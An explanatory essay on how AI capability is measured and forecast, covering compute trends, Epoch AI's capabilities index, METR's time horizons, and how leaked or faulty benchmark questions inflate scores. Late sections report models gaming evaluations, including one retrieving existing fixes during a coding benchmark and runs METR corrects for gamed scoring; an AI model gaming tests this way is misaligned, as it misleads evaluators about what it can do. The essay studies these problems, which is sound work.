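This predicts exactly the same score for every model on every test. Measured by K, though, the five models have values of 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55, which is explosive growth. No set of scores could show whether C or K is the right measure of capability. IQ has the same weakness, as Lewis notes, because its designers fixed the spacing of its scale by convention.

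K divided by J is the odds of a correct answer, so doubling K doubles the odds on every question. Lewis accepts that a carefully built test could put those odds on a true ratio scale, much as chess ratings can be converted into odds of winning. But that scale would measure how well a model answers questions, and doubling the odds of answering math questions correctly isn't the same as doubling mathematical ability. Lewis makes similar objections to composite indexes and METR's time horizons.

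The argument is sound, but it doesn't apply to many forecasts. Saying that this year's best model is better than last year's only requires ranking the two. Predicting that a model will score above 90 percent on a particular test by 2028 also requires only the order of scores, and anyone can check the result without a theory of capability. The forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned were of this kind. Dated milestones, such as the first AI proof of a famous conjecture, don't need a scale at all. But even ranking models by their scores depends on a sound answer key. In Gema and colleagues' virology sample, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 ranked 16th on all the questions and first on the questions without errors.

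Lewis's conclusion is also too strong for sudden changes. Whether a long, gentle curve bends up or down depends on the units, but a trend that abruptly doubles its speed does so at the same date on any scale that smoothly stretches the original, including both C and K. Such breaks are hard to establish because developers release models at irregular intervals and scores are noisy. A new set of tests can itself introduce a break. Lewis suspects that this explains at least part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models and researchers wrote many new tests of reasoning.

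Researchers may still develop a proper unit for AI capability. The size of a degree differed between early thermometers filled with different liquids, and physicists needed many years of experiment and theory to settle on one temperature scale. They had fixed points such as freezing and boiling, and Lewis sees few equivalents for AI. Until someone finds them, the argument applies most strongly to forecasts that extend a capability curve for decades, because these depend on how the scale is spaced far above the level of any existing model.

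### Compute has a unit, but for the wrong quantity

Compute has none of these problems as long as the question is about compute. FLOP form a ratio scale, so zero means no computation and 2 × 10^25 is exactly twice 10^25. FLOP counts also have no guessing level and no answer key.

But FLOP measure an input. Ten times as much compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable, and without a unit of capability nobody can say how many times more capable it becomes. The training compute needed to reach a given capability also falls over time, by a factor of about six each year according to Epoch AI's estimate. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match an old model with about 1/200 of its compute.

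The amount of training compute needed for a given gain in score also differs between model families. GPT-3's arithmetic performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while that of Google's LaMDA jumped at about 10^23, five times as much. Wei and colleagues warned that no single measure captures every aspect of scale.

Charts of training compute almost always have a logarithmic axis, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same space. This is sensible, because on an ordinary axis a few recent training runs would flatten all the others against zero, and compute that grows by a constant factor would not form a straight line. But anyone who reads that line as steady progress in AI is assuming that each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability. This is the choice between C and K again. An ordinary axis would make it look as if almost all progress had happened in the last few years.

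Cotra's method doesn't need equal steps, because it forecasts a milestone, the date when enough compute becomes affordable. But she still had to convert a level of capability into an amount of compute, and her estimate of that amount spanned 22 orders of magnitude.

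## Statistical scales that join many benchmarks

Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's measure of task length, both published in 2025, cover a wider range of ability than any single test. They are the main attempts to address benchmarks' limited range and lack of a common scale, and forecasters soon relied on them. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, described METR's measure as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

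### How one model can link two tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method uses the exam designers' score curve, but without knowing the models' capabilities or the tests' difficulties and slopes in advance. The only data are a table of scores, which has many gaps because developers and researchers run each model on only some of the tests.

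A small example shows how they can still fill in the rest. Suppose that there are three models and two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | no result |
| Model Q | 88% | 50% |
| Model R | no result | 73% |

If the older test's difficulty is set at 0, model P, which scores 50 percent on it, also has a capability of 0. Model Q scores 88 percent on that test, which puts its capability at 2. Q scores 50 percent on the newer test, so that test has a difficulty of 2. Model R scores 73 percent on the newer test, which puts its capability one unit above the test's difficulty, at 3. P and R have no test in common, but Q's scores on both tests place them on the same scale. Without Q, any difficulty for the newer test would fit the scores.

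In practice the slopes are unknown too, so each benchmark needs results from several models at different levels of capability. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those would link the benchmarks poorly. They had to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, with about five scores for each unknown.

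Benchmark scores cannot determine the scale's zero point or unit, however many are collected. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the gaps between capability and difficulty stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense language test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

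The model is fitted by least squares. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, compares the predicted scores with the real ones, and adjusts all the numbers until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. A mild penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme where there are few scores. The fit takes seconds. It does not use release dates or training compute, so if capability turns out to rise steadily over time, the method did not assume that.

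### The trend on the joined scale

Capability on this scale has risen steadily, by about 0.55 units a year among models that set a new record on release (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. Forecasters can extend this trend past the point where any one test saturates. Ho and colleagues did so and projected a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, but they admit that it is unclear what a given score means in absolute terms.

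The scale is least reliable at the top, where forecasters need it most. Most models score near zero on the hardest benchmarks, on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those tests are. Their original error bars were also improvised, showing how far one estimate could move before the overall fit became 5 percent worse. Epoch AI has since switched the index to a Bayesian model, and Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

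Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate of progress. The best-fitting break in the trend came in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. By itself this is weak evidence of acceleration, because the ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2, and the same procedure detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time in simulated data that had none.

A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), is more convincing. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four data series and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. The series were the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of math tests and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test. On the first three, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three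 times as fast. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on the ECI has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without external tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on that kind of setting. But its data covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in trend with any confidence. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on math and programming, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. AI progress may not have accelerated as much in other areas.

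There are signs of another acceleration, but outsiders can't check them. METR assessed progress at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the result as capabilities advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also keeps its own version of the ECI, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because the two sets of data have too little in common.

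### METR's time horizon

METR starts from tasks instead of benchmarks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) combined two existing sets of software and research tasks with 66 new short ones, to cover work that takes a person anywhere from one second to 16 hours. To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average.

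AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. For every model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln H − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, b is the slope and H is the time horizon. The formula is the same score curve as before, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. The chance of success is 50 percent when t equals H, so METR finds the horizon at the point where the curve crosses that level. With a slope of 1, the formula simplifies to H / (H + t). A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

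The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because people could split them up.

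Human time has a clear advantage over the ECI's unit because an hour doesn't depend on which other models or tests are in the sample. Lewis's objection still applies to comparisons of capability, but people know what a two-hour task is.

The 2025 paper put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024.

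### The revisions

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version with more tasks and ran 14 of the models on it:

| | First version | January 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

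The figure for the period since 2019 stayed about the same, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Recent progress looked considerably faster, mostly because the tasks had changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which can happen when there is no fixed rule for choosing them. The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval, but the revision shows that the choice of tasks can change a trend's doubling time by about a fifth.

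Only five of the 31 long tasks had completion times measured on people, and the rest had estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she had joined METR, gives this as one reason why the latest readings are much noisier than those of 2025. The other is the shortage of long tasks. When a model completes nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50 percent at a task length where there are few or no tasks, and a couple of lucky runs can move the crossing a long way.

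The revision helped for a while. Moving from the first set of tasks to the second lowered the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new estimate was 5 hours and 20 minutes, with an interval of roughly 3 to 12 hours. But for Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 66 hours, about 5.5 times the estimate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's scale was therefore showing the ceiling effect a little over a year after its publication.

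METR again responded by writing harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) used new tasks with checkable answers, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. The report's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

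The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which models got weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### Whether the two scales agree

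Ho and colleagues tested their capability scores against METR's first set of horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60 percent of the models that had both, then used it to predict the rest. The line accounted for 85 percent of the variation (an R² of 0.85). Some correlation is expected because both measures rise over time, but joining the benchmarks still added information. Scores on single benchmarks also rise, yet they predicted the horizon less well, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks that had enough data.

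The fitted line converts a capability score C into a horizon in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Applied to models for which Ho and colleagues list a score, it gives the following:

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
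| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 109 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

The formula gets the order of magnitude right across a nearly thirtyfold range. It also magnifies small errors, since a difference of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by about 45 percent. Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, because the formula converts a capability of 4.4 into about 1,900 hours, nearly a year of full-time work. Reading them as working weeks would understate the forecast by a factor of about four.

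The predictions in the table are furthest off for the two Claude models, which can handle software tasks one and a half to two times as long as predicted from their overall capability. Ho and colleagues noticed the same pattern in individual benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the fit predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic has trained its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

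### Whether one number can describe a model

Misfits like these are the basis of an objection to the whole approach, which is that a single capability score makes sense only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. Psychologists have argued over a similar claim about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones, and proposed that a general factor explained this.

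Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor in language models and asked whether it is fading. His tool was principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. If models differed only in general ability, this first component would account for nearly all of it. On four tests (MMLU, two math benchmarks and a coding benchmark), Krakauer found that its share rose and then fell:

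| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall as specialization, caused by reasoning models that excel at long chains of deduction but not at recalling facts. The evidence for the last step is very weak. With only four models, the first component would explain around 60 percent of the variance on average even if the four tests were unrelated, so 64 percent is compatible with almost anything. He himself writes that so few models cannot confirm a second factor. Saturation also makes the result harder to interpret. By late 2024, the best models scored near the top of MMLU and of GSM8K, one of the two math tests, and correlations mean little when scores hardly differ.

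There is better evidence for specialization in the current index. Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the ECI for math and software engineering, on the same scale as the general one. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these scores for two leading models:

| Model | General ECI | Math | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
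| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Someone choosing a model for programming would make a mistake by relying on the general score. The gap between math and software scores matters much less for long-run forecasts. Astra's two scores are 6 points apart, which is about five months of progress at 14 points a year. At that rate, the general score would rise by 70 points over five years.

A single number fits benchmark scores well across several years because, as Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything. Pooling them produces strong correlations between benchmarks, whatever the cause. That is acceptable to a forecaster, because a long-run chart is meant to show the difference between early and late models. But the correlations can't show whether abilities will keep rising together. If developers began to put most of their effort into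 a few fields, a rising index could hide stalled progress in others.

### Tests written with the models in view

Benchmark designers routinely target the weaknesses of earlier AI models. Krakauer notes that researchers design benchmarks knowing what models can do, and that developers then optimize their models for known benchmarks, a feedback loop that human tests such as IQ tests don't have. This loop could distort a joined scale in at least three ways.

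Some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, exclude questions that current models can answer. The models used to filter the questions then score lower than they would on an ordinary test of the same subject. A later model that wasn't used for filtering doesn't have this handicap, so some of its apparent gain comes from the filtering.

Second, researchers like to write tests in fields where models are improving and answers are easy to check, and every such test gives those fields more weight in the scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that weights in their method can be arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would give it about twice the influence on the result, even though the questions and answers would be the same. They suggest fitting the statistical model to individual questions instead, but many benchmarks have no published results for each question.

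The third is that developers train for the tests. Ho and colleagues concede in their summary that a model can do very well on particular benchmarks without improving more broadly. Using many benchmarks reduces the effect of training for any one of them, but it doesn't help if developers train for all the famous ones.

METR's revision comes closest to measuring how much the choice of tests matters. With the new tasks, recent growth looked faster but still appeared exponential. A distortion of that size is tolerable over a year or two, but it compounds over ten. A horizon that doubles every 165 days would double about 22 times in a decade, while one that doubles every 131 days would double about 28 times, so the second forecast would end up about 50 times higher.

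### Mostly software

METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR used less detailed data to examine other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The growth rate measured on software tasks may therefore apply to other work better than the horizon length does.

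Even within software and research, the level may not carry over to everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is a commentator, and the comparison relies on two conversions, each with its own error. Some of the gap is also expected, since METR had already found that models do worse on messier tasks and score lower when people judge the whole piece of work. But a factor of 33 is too large to ignore, so a forecaster who wants to know when AI will do a month of real research can't simply read the date off METR's chart.

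### Leaks travel along the links

A joined scale also inherits any contamination in its component tests, and the links between tests can spread it. In the example of the three models, suppose Model Q had seen some of the older test's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73 percent instead of 88. Its true capability would then be 1, not 2. The newer test, on which it scored 50 percent, would have a difficulty of 1, and Model R would have a capability of 2. The leak therefore raised R's estimate by one unit, even though R never took the older test.

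In the real data, each test has many links, so one tainted score does far less damage. But if questions from an old test gradually spread across the internet, most newer models will have seen some of them, and the resulting higher scores will look the same in the fit as a general rise in ability. Epoch AI deliberately keeps old tests such as GSM8K and MMLU in the index because the series couldn't reach back to older models without them, but their questions have also had the longest time to leak.

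METR's scale is probably less exposed to leaked tasks and gamed scoring. METR keeps its tasks private, and when it gets a model through an outside provider, it looks for a provider that won't store them. Its staff also review runs in which a model seems to have gamed the scoring and correct the results. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust METR for much of this.

### What remains of the case for compute

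Neither the ECI nor the time horizon existed when Amodei and Hernandez published their compute chart in 2018 or when Cotra published her report in 2020. Both scales depend on many models that can attempt the same varied tasks, and few such models existed then. Forecasters now have much less reason to rely on compute instead of benchmarks, but that doesn't mean the early forecasters chose badly.

The complaint about range largely no longer applies to the years since about 2023. A forecaster can now draw one line through GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. The line also shows the change of pace that came with reasoning models. A chart of training compute alone couldn't have shown that change, because much of it came from new training methods and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

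Compute data still go back much further than either scale. Sevilla and colleagues' record starts in 1952, while METR's series starts with GPT-2 in 2019. METR didn't rerun its three oldest models in the revision, because they would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Nobody can extend either scale to AlexNet or to the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, which could not have attempted any of the tasks.

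Both scales depend on a supply of harder tests, each of which has to appear while some models can still link it to the older ones. Measuring compute does not require new tests. A trend extended for ten years also soon reaches values that people could not verify. If the horizon started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months, it would exceed 100 million years of full-time work in 2036. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, it would be about 2,000 years. The two results differ by a factor of more than 70,000, and METR could not time a person on tasks of either length. Compute forecasts are just as sensitive to the assumed growth rate, but people will still be able to check them.

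These scales only partly answer the complaint that benchmarks lack a common scale. The ECI's unit is set by convention, and METR's is meaningful mainly for software. Still, both are closer to what forecasters want to know than a count of operations. The joined scales now look like the better guide to what AI can do over a few years. For forecasts over several decades, compute has the longer and steadier record, but forecasters who start from it still have to guess what capabilities it will produce.

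## Fresh tests and audits: how far leaked questions inflate scores

Combining many tests into one scale doesn't help if the scores themselves are too high. Leaked questions can raise a score by more than they raise ability. So can training a model on material that resembles the test, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions, or trying many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. These problems need different remedies, because a newly written test removes the advantage gained from leaked questions but not from the other two practices.

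### A new test written to match an old one

One way to measure inflation is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. Writers for the data company Scale AI produced 2,108 problems without using a language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues dropped any problem where the two answers differed. After further checks, 1,205 problems remained, and these became the new test, GSM1k.

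The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. People who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. Fourteen people working under a time limit solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8K's publication, also each scored about the same on both tests.

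The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new test. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, but the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. On tests of this size, a model that scores 80 percent can show a gap of about 3 points by chance, so the result rules out large inflation in the leading models' scores, but not small inflation.

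GSM8K was also easy for those models by 2024, which limits how much a leak could add. Suppose that a model can solve a share p of unseen questions and recalls the answers to a share L of the test. If the recalled questions are of average difficulty,

score = p + L(1 − p)

If a model recalls the answers to a share L of the questions and could have solved a share p of them anyway, leaks inflate its score by L(1 − p). A model that recalls half the answers gains 2.5 points if it could have solved 95 percent of the questions anyway, but 30 points if it could have solved only 40 percent. Leaks therefore inflate scores most on hard tests, which still separate frontier models.

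Leaked questions explained only part of the drops. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to drop further on the new test, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the most inflated scores showed little sign of having been trained on GSM8K's test questions. The Llemma models' training data contained a few of those questions, yet their scores were hardly inflated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or chose among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. The models with inflated scores also had real ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

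*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports a similar comparison for programming, in which two models attempted 89 coding tasks and then versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. These drops are larger than any on GSM1k, but they are weaker evidence of inflation, because a modified task can be harder than the original and 89 tasks leave a margin of error of several points.

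The 89 original tasks came from DeepSWE, which was itself a fresh test in May 2026. VentureBeat reported at the time that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero on it, compared with 39 percent on an older coding test. DeepSWE is also harder, so leaks may not explain the whole difference. If the later drops reflect overfitting, DeepSWE stayed fresh for about six months.

### Models that recite the test

A model with very little ability can do well on leaked questions. For *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a small version of GPT-2 on test questions from a public leaderboard. It scored well on the tests it had seen but did not generalize to others.

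Finding accidental leaks is harder, because developers rarely publish their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) by giving them a few solved examples and one question, then letting them keep writing after the answer. Some went on to reproduce other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer. One model copied the misspelling "examble" from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

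The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong and recalculated each model's average on 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 74% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it probably overstates the effect of the leaks it detects, because it also removes credit for questions the model could have solved unaided. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80.1 percent of the questions, and its score falls from 91.2 to 17.2 percent. Those 17.2 points all come from the 19.9 percent of questions it did not recite, so it got about 86 percent of them right. The adjustment attributes 74 points of ERNIE's score to leaks, while comparing its original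 score with its accuracy on the unrecited questions attributes only about 5. The second estimate is probably too low, since a model that has seen four-fifths of a test has most likely seen the rest. The study is therefore very good evidence that questions leaked, but it leaves the size of the inflation uncertain.

### Practice on the type of question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of practice rather than leaks. They compared 56 base models trained before or after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report adding question-and-answer material to their training data. They fitted the formula

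accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The advantage of newer models at equal compute, θ, was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

They then gave every model the same extra training, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Giving the extra training only to older models produced gaps of 9 and 22 points, similar to the original ones.

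Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, helped distinguish practice at multiple choice from memorized answers. In their usual format, which doesn't list the answer options, newer models had no advantage. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice, newer models had an advantage about as large as on MMLU. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so practice is the better explanation.

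Practice of this kind is not cheating, and it may really make a model better at word problems, but it would be wrong to treat the whole gain as an improvement in general reasoning.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how leaks can combine with faulty questions. Its 500 bug reports come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the code as it was before the bug was fixed, and must fix it without seeing the tests that will grade its work. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removed those they considered unfair.

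It became a standard measure of coding ability. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, a slower pace than before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

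- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One required a function called get_annotation, a name that the bug report never mentions.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the report didn't ask for. One report described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1 percent had various other problems.

That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, even if the 362 unaudited problems are sound. An earlier estimate on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page was 5 to 10 percent. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6 percent. A score of 80.9 percent was therefore already near the limit for a model with no inside knowledge.

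Some models had seen test problems before. In an audit by OpenAI, GPT-5 questioned Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three models, each from a different company, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. The audit doesn't report the share of problems each model had seen, so it can't show how many points the leaks added to scores.

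GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped in at least one case by its knowledge of later versions of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the entire rise over the previous six months. Leaks could therefore have produced the whole rise, but this rough comparison doesn't prove that they did, because earlier models may have solved some of the same problems. Leaks help most on the faulty problems, where narrow tests require specific function names that a model can reproduce if it has memorized the original fix. Once models have solved most of the sound problems, further gains increasingly come from memory.

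The tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to about half of the 500 problems, and the scores of the top five agents fell by an average of 14.6 points. Whether a project would accept a fix that passes is a separate question.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming another test. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because only about 70 percent of the tasks were sound.

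Some models also look up answers during the test. Jain of Cursor, a coding-tool company, found in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63 percent of its successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. Scores dropped sharply when the testers restricted internet access and hid the projects' later history, which Epoch AI already does in its runs of SWE-bench Verified.

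### Publishing the best of many versions

Selective reporting can raise a score without any leak or special training. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many private versions and were free to publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

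Every rating contains some chance error, so the highest of several ratings is probably too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 21 points, implying a standard error of about 11. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 21 points too high on average. Those extra points would raise its predicted share of wins against an equally good model from 50 to 53 percent. The effect on ability estimates is small, but it can move a model several places in a close ranking.

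Singh and colleagues' simulations gave larger but inconsistent effects. They report about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. It adds that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that any developer could test privately under a policy published in March 2024. It also promised to label some ratings provisional until enough new votes had arrived. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models.

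LMArena is right that new votes remove the chance error, but they don't remove the advantage of picking the version that voters like best. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions. LMArena regards helping developers find their best version as a useful service. A forecaster also needs to know whether voters' preferences track the ability being forecast.

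### Whether the inflation is constant or growing

Inflation that stays the same raises every point on a chart but leaves the slope unchanged. Growing inflation looks like progress. Suppose that models really improve from 40 to 60 percent on a test over two years. One series of scores is always 10 points too high. In the other, models recall none of the answers at first, then 20 percent, then 40 percent:

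| Year | Real ability | Constant inflation | Growing leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 76% |
| Gain | 20 points | 20 points | 36 points |

Even constant score inflation would make a forecast of when models will reach 90 percent a year too early. If the leak grows, the apparent rate of progress is nearly twice the real rate.

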